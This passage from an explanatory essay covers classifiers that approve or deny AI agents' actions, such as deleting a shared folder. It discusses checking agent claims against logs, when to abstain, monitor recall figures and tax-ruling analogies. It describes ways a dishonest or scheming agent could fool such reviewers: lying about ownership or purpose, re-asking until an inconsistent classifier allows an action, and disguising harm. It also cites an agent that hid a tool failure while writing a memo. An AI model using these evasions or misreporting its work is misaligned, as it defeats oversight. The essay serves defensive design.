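| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the model was not given the effects, adding the dialogue made it safer, although it also blocked more harmless commands. When it was given the effects, adding the dialogue made the results slightly worse. That fits the case for excluding testimony, but the difference in harm is one task against eight, and each task ran only once. The tasks also suit the method, because nobody had asked for the damage and the damage alone was enough to show that something was wrong. Wu and colleagues note that deleting the same files can be what one user wants and a disaster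 for another.

This method often can't establish ownership. A trial deletion of scratch-07 would show which files disappear, but not that another team needs them next week. To learn that, the classifier would need an ownership record or a message from someone who knows.

Purpose can be even harder to judge. Suppose a company lets agents export its customer list for an audit but not for marketing. Both exports use the same command and produce the same file. If the user's message doesn't give the purpose, only the agent can, so a classifier that ignores what the agent says must allow both exports or block both. The company could rewrite its rule to depend on something the classifier can see, such as allowing exports only to the auditors' storage. This would block an honest audit that needs the file elsewhere, but a false statement of purpose would no longer get an export approved. The new rule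 fails if the marketing team can also open the auditors' storage, because the destination then doesn't show which use the file is for.

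## Weighing the agent's statements and checking them

A classifier can also read the agent's statements and check them before ruling. If the agent says "I created this folder", the classifier looks up who created it and rules on what it finds. This lets a truthful agent get approval that a classifier without access to its statements would often deny. A false statement doesn't help the agent if the record contradicts it, even if the agent believed what it said.

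Reading the agent's account also makes checking easier, because confirming a fact usually takes less work than discovering it. If the agent says it created scratch-07 last Tuesday during job 4471, the classifier has one log entry to look for. The classifier also sees any admissions the agent makes, and it needs to check only the facts that its ruling depends on.

The danger is that the classifier accepts the agent's statement without checking it. The approach works only if the classifier uses the statement to choose where to look, then bases its answer on what it finds in the record.

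### What OpenAI's reviewer reads

OpenAI's Auto-review, which rules on requests by the coding agent Codex to act outside its sandbox, follows part of this approach. According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer receives the exact request and a compact transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, and the relevant tool calls with their output. OpenAI withholds the agent's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's auto mode withholds the agent's messages and the tool output as well.

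The reviewer can check some of the agent's statements against the tool output. If the agent has searched the access log for scratch-07, the reviewer can read the result instead of relying on the agent's summary. But the agent chose the search, and if it searched for the wrong folder or covered only the past week, the result might show no other users even if there are some.

The agent can attach a justification to its request. A change to the Codex source code, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, keeps this text inside the structured request and stops Codex from repeating it as separate context when the agent retries an action. This seems sensible, because a model might treat the claim as an established fact if it appears again without a label.

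The reviewer can also run its own read-only checks, but OpenAI says it rarely does, so Auto-review mostly weighs evidence that the agent's session has already produced. Auto-review's results are therefore weak evidence of how well a reviewer would do if it checked every fact its decision depends on.

After a denial, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn. A dishonest agent can exploit conditional verdicts by learning what to say and asking again, and these limits partly address that weakness.

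### What the Auto-review figures measure

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

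The snapshot shows that the reviewer rarely obstructs the agent, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues relied largely on synthetic tests to estimate this, because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic. They report recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer catches (100 percent minus the false-negative rate).

| Test | What counts as a catch | Recall |
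|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions: unintended data transfers, weakened security, irreversible operations | The reviewer denies the action | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections: remote code execution, theft of secrets, external uploads | The reviewer denies the action | 99.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections of all kinds, including destructive deletions and data tampering | The reviewer denies the action | 90.2% |
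| MonitoringBench Hard | The reviewer would deny at least one action in the sequence | 96.1% |

The drop in recall from 99.3 to 90.2 percent is the most relevant result for the folder case, because the wider test includes destructive deletions. Recall on the added categories alone must be below 90.2 percent, since they lowered the combined figure to that level. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer let most of these cases through because it judged them not serious enough, and that the researchers often agreed.

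The MonitoringBench figure is hard to convert into a rate per action, because the reviewer gets credit for a sequence if it would deny at least one action in it. If each sequence gave the reviewer five independent chances to catch a dangerous action, a reviewer that caught 48 percent of such actions would score about 96 percent.

Auto-review missed 9.7 percent of overeager actions and auto mode missed 17 percent, but these figures don't establish that Auto-review is better at catching them. OpenAI's cases were synthetic, whereas Anthropic took its 52 from real sessions, and the confidence interval around Anthropic's figure includes 9.7 percent. Auto-review also reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. The two products use different models and policies too, so even a test on identical cases wouldn't show whether reading the agent's messages helps.

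The figures for needless blocks have a similar problem. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that users had approved. It may have been right to deny some of the remaining 0.9 percent, since users often approve requests without understanding them.

Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security. In tests, people and AI systems trying to defeat it found ways to mislead it into allowing commands the user had not approved. It is also not meant to protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. A scheming model could make a harmful request look benign, or do the harm through actions inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check. The researchers recommend other safeguards against these risks, including monitoring the agent's reasoning.

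### A reviewer that opens the file

In May 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a reviewer also named Auto-review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the example of the command "python script.py", which runs whatever the file contains. Cursor's classifier can therefore open files, list directories and search the workspace before it decides.

Cursor's announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, describes a classifier that receives the proposed call along with the user's current request and custom instructions. The announcement doesn't mention the agent's messages, so Cursor's classifier is a better example of checking than of weighing what an agent says.

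The classifier blocks around 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 percent of chats are interrupted at least once. Gomes and McPeak give no error rates, but they describe testing for "flapping", where the classifier rules inconsistently on the same case, for example allowing it six times and blocking it four. They treat this as a sign that the policy or prompt is unclear. Flapping would also let an agent get some blocked actions allowed by asking again.

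Reading files works well for finding out what a script will do, but less well for finding out who owns something, because the agent may have written the files itself. A note in scratch-07 naming the agent as the owner is no better evidence than the agent's own word. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, a separate protection can stop the agent from deleting files automatically, in which case the user would have to approve the deletion anyway.

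### Where the evidence for a fact can come from

Facts differ in how a classifier could check them.

| Source of evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The act itself | The command deletes scratch-07 | Running the command may do more than its text shows |
| A record the agent can't alter | The storage service's log names the account that created the folder | The record may be incomplete or out of date |
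| A third party's statement | Another team confirms that it doesn't need the folder | The third party may be careless or mistaken |
| None | No team will want the folder next month | Nobody can check the claim before the deletion |

A third party's statement is useful only if the agent can't invent or edit it. If the agent reports that the finance team agreed by email, the classifier still has only the agent's word. The finance team could answer the classifier directly, or sign its reply digitally so that any alteration would show. Even then, an agent could pass on signed consents from four teams and leave out a fifth team's refusal, so the classifier must know which teams it needs to hear from.

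Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, give a formal reason to insist on outside evidence. They study agents whose tools, memory or tasks change after a user has granted them authority. In their model, the user sets a maximum level of authority, and the agent can use more of it as evidence of its reliability builds up. If the agent can produce all the qualifying evidence itself, for example by passing tests it runs, their analysis can't guarantee any limit below the maximum. Guaranteeing a lower limit requires evidence that the agent's session can't produce, such as an external attestation or a human countersignature. By the same reasoning, a record the agent can write to may help catch honest mistakes, but it won't stop an agent determined to lie.

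Zhang and Zhang also distinguish conditions that a program can check mechanically from those that need judgement. A program can check from the request alone whether the agent is asking for an effect outside its permission. With an accurate view of the system, it can also detect whether the agent has since gained a new tool or delegated work to another agent. But deciding whether an action still serves the user's goal requires what they call a semantic oracle, a judge that can interpret goals.

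The paper assumes that this oracle, though it may reject some good actions, rejects every action outside the user's goal. No current language model is guaranteed to do that, and the paper leaves building a usable oracle as an open problem. Its limit on the agent's effects doesn't depend on the oracle, but it does require several other assumptions, including that the agent can't tamper with the monitor or its log. The paper offers proofs but no measurements.

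A condition can need judgement even when all the evidence is available, as when the classifier has to decide what "Clean up the PR" authorises. By contrast, the claim that no team will want scratch-07 next month takes no special judgement to understand, but the classifier has nowhere to look it up.

### Turning a statement into small checks

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) breaks a broad question about an agent's conduct into smaller ones. A language model first splits the user's instructions into atomic facts, most of them yes-or-no questions. Ordinary code extracts what it can, such as prices and dates, from structured data. A model answers the remaining questions, receiving only the relevant part of the transcript for each. The system then writes the rule in Dafny, a programming language that supports mathematical proof, and the automated solver Z3 checks whether the facts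 satisfy it.

In one example, a user with a budget of $800 asks for a trip to Paris and adds that if the agent books a flight, the hotel booking must start on the arrival day. The agent stays within budget by spending $750, but the flight arrives on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on 15 March, so the solver returns "unsafe".

The example also contains a translation error. The formal rule is

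flight booked ⇒ check-in date ≥ arrival date

so a hotel booking that started on 20 March would pass, although the user asked for the arrival day. The solver would correctly apply the wrong rule. Zhou and colleagues themselves say that most of the remaining errors come from breaking down the user's intent and from extracting facts.

FormalJudge doesn't accept the agent's explanations as evidence, but it does read the agent's answer to find out what the agent claimed. In one test, the user asked for a memo on an internal document about media ethics. The tool for reading the document failed, and the agent wrote a detailed memo anyway without mentioning the failure. The rule for this kind of deception is

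deceptive = tool error ∧ substantive answer ∧ no problem disclosed

where ∧ means "and". All three facts held, so FormalJudge labelled the agent deceptive. A model that judged the whole transcript directly labelled it honest.

With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, direct judgement was 61 to 71 percent accurate on tasks of this kind, depending on which of seven models acted as the agent. FormalJudge was 90 to 97 percent accurate. On two other benchmarks, which tested safety and compliance with instructions, FormalJudge improved on direct judgement by 5 to 23 percentage points.

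These results favour comparing claims with records, but they probably overstate the benefit. For the deception tasks, Zhou and colleagues wrote fifteen questions that closely match the failures they had planted, such as broken tools and irrelevant files. On the other two benchmarks, the reference labels came from language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself. FormalJudge also examined finished work, whereas a conduct classifier must check claims before the agent acts. It can do this for scratch-07 because the logs already exist.

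### Checking the two claims about scratch-07

If the storage service's creation log is accurate and the agent has its own account, the log shows whether the agent's claim "I created this folder" is true. If five agents share the account "build-bot", the log shows only that one of them created the folder.

"Nobody else uses it" is harder to confirm. A single entry from another team in the access log can refute it. If there are none, the log shows only that no other account opened the folder during the period it covers. A team that reads the folder twice a year may not appear in a ninety-day log. The classifier could also ask all the teams with access whether they still need the folder. Their replies would cover plans as well as past use, though a team can forget a scheduled job or change its plans.

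The classifier could write the claims as four checks:

permit = (log names this agent as creator) ∧ (access log covers the past ninety days) ∧ (no other account appears in it) ∧ (every team with access releases the folder)

The company would have to decide whether passing these checks is good enough, because they don't quite amount to "nobody else uses it".

Even an incomplete check can be much better than believing the agent or blocking every request. Of the thousand deletion requests from earlier, fifty came with a false assurance. Suppose thirty of these concern who created the folder and twenty concern who uses it. If the classifier catches all thirty by checking the creation log and fifteen of the twenty by checking the access log, five forbidden deletions get through. The false-negative rate is then 10 percent, compared with 100 percent if the classifier believes the agent. Suppose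 the classifier also mistakes a virus scanner for another user in 19 of the 950 permitted cases. The false-positive rate is then 2 percent, compared with 100 percent if it blocks everything.

### Slow checks, wrong records and late changes

One objection to checking is that it takes time, and the agent has to wait for a permission gate. Gomes and McPeak wanted a small model partly for this reason, and Cursor runs the classifier over the agent's existing connection to save a round trip. In the deception test, FormalJudge allowed 30 seconds for each question and 180 seconds for the proof. If the fifteen questions ran one after another, a verdict could take up to ten and a half minutes.

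Those are upper limits, and most actions may not need a check. In OpenAI's snapshot, only 7.2 percent of actions reached the reviewer. Looking up a creation log should take seconds, but asking five teams could take days, in which case declining to rule may be more practical.

A record may also be wrong. For example, if a company has moved its files to a new storage system, the log might list the migration program as the creator of every folder. A second record helps only if it doesn't contain the same error.

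Keeping the record outside the agent's control at least prevents the agent from tampering with it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes exporting logs of user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network activity. After a security alert, OpenAI uses these logs to work out what the user and the agent were trying to do. A classifier could consult similar logs before the agent acts. But an accurate log of a tool's output still contains any false information the tool returned.

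The facts can also change between the check and the act, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Zhang and Zhang construct a related case in which the agent's own set-up changes. A user allows an agent to run tests on a local machine. The software around the agent then loads a network service without notifying the monitor. When the agent runs the tests, their output goes to an outside server. The monitor approves each run because its information about the system is out of date, and the agent can repeat the violation without limit.

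For scratch-07, the classifier could note when anyone last changed the folder and attach that time to its approval. The storage service would then refuse the deletion if another team had saved a file since. For a script, the classifier could record a hash (a short code computed from the file's contents) and let only that version run.

Narrow approvals also help. If a Codex user overrides a denial, the approval covers one retry of the same action in the same context, and the reviewer still examines the retry. But these precautions cover only changes that happen before the agent acts, so they can't help a team that first needs the folder a week after the agent has deleted it.

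## Declining to rule when the answer turns on a fact that cannot be checked

No record shows whether another team will want scratch-07 next month. If a classifier must answer yes or no, it has to guess, and whoever relies on the verdict may not know that it guessed. The classifier could instead abstain and perhaps pass the case to someone who can find out more.

Tax authorities take many facts on trust, but they often decline to rule when the answer depends on a fact they can't check. The best argument for this practice is that an authority can contribute its knowledge of the law but can add nothing to what the taxpayer says about such a fact, so a ruling on it would only make the taxpayer's claim look official.

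### Questions the IRS leaves alone

Under section 6.02 of Revenue Procedure 2026-1, the IRS ordinarily won't rule in certain areas "because of the factual nature of the matter involved". Revenue Procedure 2026-3 lists these areas, which include any matter that is "primarily one of fact", such as the market value of a property. A taxpayer can still get a ruling by showing "unique and compelling reasons".

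The IRS refuses some other factual questions outright. For example, it won't rule on whether a taxpayer had reasonable cause or acted in good faith under the procedural part of the tax code. It also won't rule on whether a worker will be an employee or an independent contractor, though it may rule on the worker's past status. The IRS doesn't explain this difference, but a likely reason is that only past work has left evidence.

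Under the IRS rule closest to the classifier's problem, the agency ordinarily won't rule if the taxpayer or a related party is based in a country from which it can't obtain the relevant tax information. It drops this objection if that party agrees to disclose whatever the IRS requests and waives the protection of local secrecy laws. Even if the facts are ordinary, the IRS couldn't check them later, and a conditional ruling depends on that check. A classifier could likewise decline to rule on folders in a storage system whose logs it can't read until the operator gives it access to them.

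The IRS's lists of issues on which it declines to rule include issues it is still studying, as well as those that depend on the facts of a case. It can also decline for lack of resources. When it declines, it may send an information letter, which sets out well-established principles of tax law without ruling on the case.

### New Zealand's list and Australia's discretion

New Zealand used to have a broader bar. Section 91E(4)(a) of its Tax Administration Act 1994 prohibited a private ruling if the application would require the Commissioner of Inland Revenue to determine "questions of fact". The Commissioner was meant to apply the law to the facts in the application without having to decide whether they were correct. But Inland Revenue officials pointed out that a literal reading would also have prevented rulings on tax avoidance, or on whether somebody was carrying on a business, because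 those questions depend heavily on facts.

Inland Revenue's *Questions of fact* describes the narrower bar that replaced it in September 2010. The Commissioner now can't determine a "proscribed question", and there are four kinds:

- whether a fact is correct or exists;
- what a person's purpose or intention is, where the income tax legislation expressly refers to it;
- what something is worth;
- what is commercially acceptable practice, where the legislation uses that term.

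New Zealand law stops the Commissioner of Inland Revenue from finding facts, but the Commissioner may still rule on the facts as the applicant gives them. The Commissioner may ask whether those facts are correct but doesn't have to. According to Inland Revenue, a ruling can also include a fact the Commissioner can't determine as an assumption or condition.

The officials had considered giving the Commissioner a discretion to decline, but preferred a fixed list because people might disagree about how the discretion applied, which would create new grey areas. They proposed excluding intention because it could be expensive to establish, and value and commercial practice because the Commissioner had limited expertise in them. When submitters questioned the point about expertise, the officials conceded that the objection had merit, but replied in Inland Revenue's *Binding rulings* that ruling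 on a very broad range of matters would make rulings slower.

In Australia, the Commissioner of Taxation may decline to make a private ruling, or may rule on assumptions, when the ruling's correctness would depend on which assumptions the Commissioner made, for example about a future event (Taxation Administration Act 1953, Schedule 1, section 357-110). The Australian Taxation Office says it makes assumptions only in limited instances, when it is comfortable that they are appropriate and reliable.

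The leading case is *Hacon*, in which taxpayers asked whether Australia's general anti-avoidance rule would apply to a proposed transaction, and the Commissioner declined to answer. Hall & Wilcox's *Talking Tax* reports that the first judge held the refusal unlawful because he thought the Commissioner had an "imperative obligation" to request the necessary information before declining. The Full Federal Court reversed that decision and upheld the refusal, according to Sladen Legal's *Court rules on private rulings involving assumptions about future events* (2017). The Federal Court of Australia noted that much of the argument was about the meaning of "information" and "assumptions" in the statute.

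A classifier should similarly distinguish missing facts the agent could supply from those the agent can only predict. It should ask for facts the agent could supply, but asking can't settle whether any team will want scratch-07 next month, however confidently the agent answers.

### When abstaining costs less than ruling

Neither the list nor the discretion sets a limit on how much doubt is acceptable. The engineer C. K. Chow gave a general answer in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. His rule is that a system should decline to classify an input when even its best guess is too likely to be wrong, given how bad an error would be compared with declining.

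For a conduct classifier, the two possible errors usually have different costs. Let p be the probability that the stated fact is true, H the harm from permitting the act when the fact is false, and B the loss from forbidding it when the fact is true. Let c be the cost of abstaining, including any delay and any reviewer's time. The expected costs are then:

- permit: (1 − p)H
- forbid: pB
- abstain: c

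Abstaining is cheaper than forbidding when p is above c/B, and cheaper than permitting when p is below 1 − c/H. So the classifier should abstain when

c/B < p < 1 − c/H

Suppose a wrongful deletion costs $1,000, as before, a needless block costs $100 and an abstention costs $20. Only the ratios matter, so these costs are equivalent to H = 100, B = 10 and c = 2. The classifier should then abstain when p is between 0.2 and 0.98. In the running example, 950 of the thousand requests contain true assurances, so p is 0.95. Permitting a request costs $50 on average, forbidding it costs $95 and abstaining costs $20.

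The range is wide because $20 is small compared with the cost of either error. As c rises, the range narrows, and it disappears when c reaches HB/(H + B), which is about $91 here. Above that, the classifier should always rule, permitting the deletion if p is above 0.91 and forbidding it otherwise. A lower H also narrows the range. If the agent moves the folder to a holding area instead of deleting it, and a mistake costs $50 to fix, the classifier should permit the move if p is above 0.6.

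The classifier also doesn't need a precise estimate of p when abstaining is best over a wide range of values. We may not know how often agents are right when they say that no team will want a folder next month. But if the plausible answers run from 50 to 95 percent, abstaining is best for all of them.

The formula applies only if the verdict depends on the fact. If the verdict is the same whether or not the fact is true, the classifier should give that verdict, since abstaining would cost $20 and gain nothing.

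### The probability that this requester is right

In the formula, p is the probability that the fact is true, given that this requester chose to state it. It isn't how often agents in general own the folders they want to delete, or how convincing the statement sounds.

Suppose 1,000 agents each ask to delete a folder, and 600 of them created the folder themselves. If only those 600 claim to have created it, every claim is true and p is 1. But if the claim gets the deletion approved and false claims carry no penalty, the other 400 have a reason to make it too. If they all do, p is 0.6, the same as before any agent made the claim, so the claim gives the classifier no information. A penalty for false claims might make the claim informative again, if the agents respond to penalties.

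This is also a reason to distrust an estimate of p based on past requests. If 5 percent of assurances were false when nothing depended on them, that share may rise once the classifier starts approving deletions because of them. Even if the agents stay honest, an attacker who wants a deletion approved now knows which false fact to plant.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a 2026 document on how they should think and behave, gives similar advice about users. Because Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asking which way of responding would be best overall. It also says some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one in a thousand, or one in a million, of those people would misuse the answer. In the notation above, a one-in-a-thousand risk justifies forbidding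 when H is more than 999 times B.

This advice is about answering people, but it also applies well to agents. The classifier's ruling acts as a policy for every agent that might send the same words, including agents that are mistaken or that an attacker has misled.

### When a check is worth its price

If a check costs v and always gives the right answer, it is better than abstaining whenever v is less than c. Most checks are less reliable. The two log checks on scratch-07 from the previous section caught 45 of the fifty false assurances and wrongly flagged 19 of the 950 true ones:

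| Result of the log checks | Requests | True assurances | False assurances | p after the checks | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 936 | 931 | 5 | 0.995 | Permit |
| Fail | 64 | 19 | 45 | 0.30 | Abstain |

With the costs above, the classifier should abstain on the 64 requests that fail the checks rather than block them, because abstaining costs $1,280 and blocking all of them would cost $1,900 in needless blocks. The five false assurances that pass cost another $5,000, for a total of $6,280. Abstaining on all thousand requests would cost $20,000, so the checks are worthwhile if they cost less than $13.72 per request, as a log search almost certainly does.

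Even an easy check is useless if its result would be the same whether the fact was true or false. For example, the access log can't show a project that another team hasn't started yet.

Inland Revenue's *Factual reviews* describes how New Zealand checks a critical factual condition, such as a market value, when a taxpayer's ruling depends on it. The check is separate from the ruling. Specialists discuss the evidence with the taxpayer for up to three months and then send a green, amber or red letter. Green means the condition is likely to hold, red means it isn't likely to, and amber means the specialists couldn't reach a view in that time. After a green letter, Inland Revenue will test the condition in an audit only in exceptional circumstances, as long as the taxpayer keeps to the facts it described.

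When a fact cannot be checked, Inland Revenue declines to rule only if the condition is both "potentially contentious" and central to whether the ruling would be useful. This makes sense because checking a fact can be worth the effort only if the fact is in doubt and the verdict depends on it.

### Whether models know when to ask

All this assumes that a model can recognise when to abstain. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests a related skill with 156 short scenarios. Each gives a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model must choose whether to act, ask the user for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse for some other reason, such as harm.

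A user can consent to the deletion of their own files, but their consent doesn't make it true that nobody else uses the scratch-07 folder. An agent that asks "May I delete this?" may get a yes from someone who doesn't know who created it.

Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and at least two of them agreed on 149. Pochampally then ran ten models on every scenario five times. The percentages below show how often each model's response matched the majority label, and how often it erred in each direction on whether to act:

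| Model | Same response as annotators | Acted when they would not | Held back when they would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4 | 20.2 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9 | 25.3 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7 | 36.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5 | 40.3 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4 | 43.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0 | 41.5 | 22.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7 | 38.5 | 26.7 |
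| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1 | 54.8 | 19.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5 | 55.3 | 23.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6 | 58.8 | 25.8 |

These poor scores show fairly little about whether models can tell a missing fact from missing permission, because the annotators often disagreed with each other and their majority labels included only eight requests for a fact and one refusal.

The more useful results come from 48 matched pairs of scenarios that differ in one feature. Every model became much less willing to act when the user hadn't asked for the action, with falls of 78 to 100 percentage points. Raising the stakes had a much less consistent effect, from no change to 65 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the annotators most often, yet its willingness to act didn't change in any of the twelve pairs that varied the stakes. The threshold 1 − c/H depends directly on the stakes, so that model can't have been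 applying anything like it. (Some of these pairs also changed something else by accident, so the exact sizes are uncertain.)

Models also asked less when they had to do the task themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5 percent of its judgements on proposed actions, but when it worked on the same scenarios with tools, it ended only 4.2 percent of its attempts with a question to the user. All ten models shifted in this direction. Pochampally can't say why, because the two set-ups differed in several ways. Still, the shift is a reason to have a separate classifier decide when to ask, instead of relying on the agent to stop itself.

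In a further test, three of the models followed explicit written rules almost perfectly. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on cases where the model should act and cases where it should ask, was at least 97.3 percent. This result supports giving classifiers a New Zealand-style list. An operator could work out the thresholds in advance and write them as rules such as "if no record confirms who created the folder and the deletion is permanent, do not rule". The model would then only have to apply the rules, which seems easier than working out the thresholds itself.

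### Referring the doubtful cases to a person

One shortcut is to let the model abstain when its reported confidence is low. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a proxy that does this. It sits between an agent and its tools and uses a language model to label each tool by its consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. The user's rules then determine whether the proxy allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. If the model's confidence in a label is below 0.6, the proxy asks the user.

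Only three of 120 tools fell below that threshold. In a simulation where the user banned one category of action at a time, the proxy failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in the banned category. Asking about low-confidence labels reduced this to 11 percent but raised the share of other tools that the proxy stopped needlessly from 4 to 7 percent. The model had made most of the errors confidently.

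The model's confidence also doesn't measure whether the information it receives is true. It labels a tool from the name and description supplied by the tool's developer, which are also self-reported. A clear but false description could therefore produce a confident label, although Yan didn't test misleading descriptions. Similarly, a classifier may be very sure what an agent means by "I created this folder" without any evidence that the claim is true. A better rule is to abstain when only the agent's word supports a fact that determines the ruling.

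Abstention can leave the agent to act without guidance, which is a common objection to it. If the IRS declines to rule, for example, the taxpayer can usually go ahead, report the transaction as it sees fit and face an examination later. A permission gate, however, controls whether the pending act runs. If the act runs without a ruling, abstaining is the same as permitting. The gate should therefore hold an irreversible act until someone decides, and c must include the harm from the delay. In the meantime, the agent can carry on with other work or move the folder somewhere recoverable.

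The more serious objection is that abstention overloads the people who receive the cases. A classifier that refers cases to a person creates work, unlike a tax authority, which saves itself work by declining because the decision goes back to the taxpayer. At two minutes each, the thousand deletion requests would take a reviewer more than 33 hours. Running the log checks first would leave only 64 requests, which would take just over two hours.

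Reviewers also make mistakes. Yan had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group approved or denied every action, a second saw only the actions that a model had escalated, and a third wrote standing rules first. When the software asked about an action that went beyond the task, the first group approved it 40 percent of the time, the second 46 percent and the third 67 percent. The third group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most of its rules only postponed the decision.

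Some of those approvals were harmless, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and nobody's real files were at risk. But the rates show how much the formula depends on the reviewer. Let a be the share of false claims that a reviewer approves and t the cost of the review itself. If reviewers never block a true claim, then

c = t + (1 − p)aH

With t at $20 and p at 0.95, c is $20 + $50a. If a reviewer approves 40 percent of false claims, the cost is $40, which is less than the $50 cost of permitting everything. At 67 percent, the cost is about $53, and the classifier would do better to permit all thousand deletions without asking. The testers in Anthropic's study, who refused only 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands, would raise the cost further.

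Abstention is worthwhile only if the person who receives the case knows more than the classifier or can find out more. The reviewer for scratch-07 should be someone from a team with access to the folder, not just whoever is running the agent. If reviewers have time for only some of the cases, they should get the ones where abstaining helps most, which are those where the better of the two verdicts has an expected loss furthest above c.

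### What the classifier should send back

The classifier must also decide what to tell the agent when it abstains. It could just reply "No ruling". This gives a dishonest agent the least help, because it doesn't reveal which fact matters. But an honest agent can't tell what is missing either, and may waste time trying other ways to delete the folder.

Asking for evidence is better than declining to rule if the evidence exists and the agent can't forge it. The classifier might ask for the storage service's log entry naming the folder's creator, or for permission to read the log itself. New Zealand's tax authority, Inland Revenue, also asks for additional information if necessary before it declines an application as incomplete, according to its *What we can rule on*. But if the classifier asks for proof that no team will want the folder next month, the agent can only repeat its prediction.

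The request should also be specific. When a model in Pochampally's tests stopped to ask something, the researcher replied with a standard approval. The model then called the tool 97.5 percent of the time if it had simply asked for permission, but only a third of the time if it had asked about timing, because the approval didn't say when to act.

A conditional verdict gives the most information, which helps a human reviewer but can also help a dishonest agent. The classifier can therefore send each a different message. It could tell the agent only that the deletion is on hold, and tell the reviewer, "Permitted if no other team needs this folder. The log shows no other users in ninety days, and nobody has confirmed future plans." The reviewer can then settle that one question without reading the whole transcript.

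The conditional verdict alone may be enough for a protective ruling. Even after sending a red letter, Inland Revenue must issue the ruling with its condition unless the taxpayer withdraws the application. A gate that did the same would let through a deletion it had assessed as forbidden.

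## What a false statement should do to the ruling

Suppose an authority rules that the agent may delete scratch-07, the agent deletes it, and one of the agent's statements then turns out to be false. The folder's owner claims $1,000 from the operator, and the operator points to the ruling. The law might treat the ruling as void from the start, or leave it standing but hold that it doesn't cover this deletion. It might annul the ruling only if the holder knew or should have known of the error, or withdraw it on terms that depend on good faith. (The IRS's retroactive revocation is closest to voiding.)

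The choice matters mainly for protective rulings. Once a permission gate has let an act run, the only thing left to void is any standing permission for later acts. Legislatures did not write these rules with AI agents in mind, so we have to infer their effect on scratch-07 from their wording.

### Treating the ruling as if it never existed

India's Central Goods and Services Tax Act 2017 lets businesses ask for advance rulings on how the tax applies to them. Section 104, which the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India reproduces in *Advance ruling to be void in certain circumstances*, covers rulings that an applicant obtained by "fraud or suppression of material facts or misrepresentation of facts". The authority may declare such a ruling void from the start, but only after giving the applicant a chance to be heard. The Act then applies to the applicant as if the ruling had never existed.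 The authority doesn't have to void the ruling, so it can presumably overlook a harmless slip.

Section 104 gives no reasons, but the best argument for it is that a ruling obtained with false facts is about a different case, so the applicant has no claim to keep it. Voiding the ruling removes whatever the applicant gained from the falsehood, without anyone having to work out which parts of the ruling depended on it. This argument does not settle whether voiding also deters false statements.

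It isn't clear how much fault section 104 requires. Fraud involves dishonesty, and "suppression" suggests the applicant deliberately withheld something. "Misrepresentation" may be broader. In Indian contract law it includes a false assertion "not warranted by the information of the person making it", even if that person believes it (Indian Contract Act 1872, section 18). A tax authority doesn't have to use that definition, but under it an agent that guessed who created the folder would lose the ruling, while one that relied on a convincing forged log might keep it.

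### Leaving the ruling in place but outside the case

Under section 91EB(2) of New Zealand's Tax Administration Act 1994, a private ruling "does not apply" to the extent that the actual arrangement is "materially different from the arrangement identified in the ruling". The subsection gives a material omission or misrepresentation in the application the same effect. No official has to revoke the ruling, which remains correct about the case it describes but does not cover the taxpayer's actual case.

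Inland Revenue's *When is an arrangement considered to be “materially different” from the arrangement* (2018) defines a material difference as one "capable of affecting the tax outcome referred to in the ruling". In one of its examples, a company's ruling on a bank loan still applies when the company borrows from a different bank on identical terms. In another, a share dealer gets a ruling on shares in one foreign company but buys shares in a second company instead. She loses the ruling's protection because the second company's shares might qualify for an exemption, whether or not they do.

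This reading follows an Australian case, *Carey v Field* (2002), in which the applicant argued that a difference is material only if it changes the tax outcome. Justice Merkel disagreed. He thought withdrawing a ruling people could no longer safely rely on gave them more certainty than keeping it. By the same reasoning, an agent with a ruling on scratch-07 couldn't use it to delete scratch-08 just because it believed the two were alike.

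The best argument for non-application is that it removes no more protection than the error requires. If a difference could affect only a company's goods and services tax, the part of the ruling on income tax survives. If the arrangement changes halfway through, the ruling still covers everything up to the change. The drawback is that nobody tells the holder when its protection has lapsed. Inland Revenue invites taxpayers who are unsure to ask, and may require them to apply for a new ruling. An agent could do this with hardly any trouble, though it is a burden for a company.

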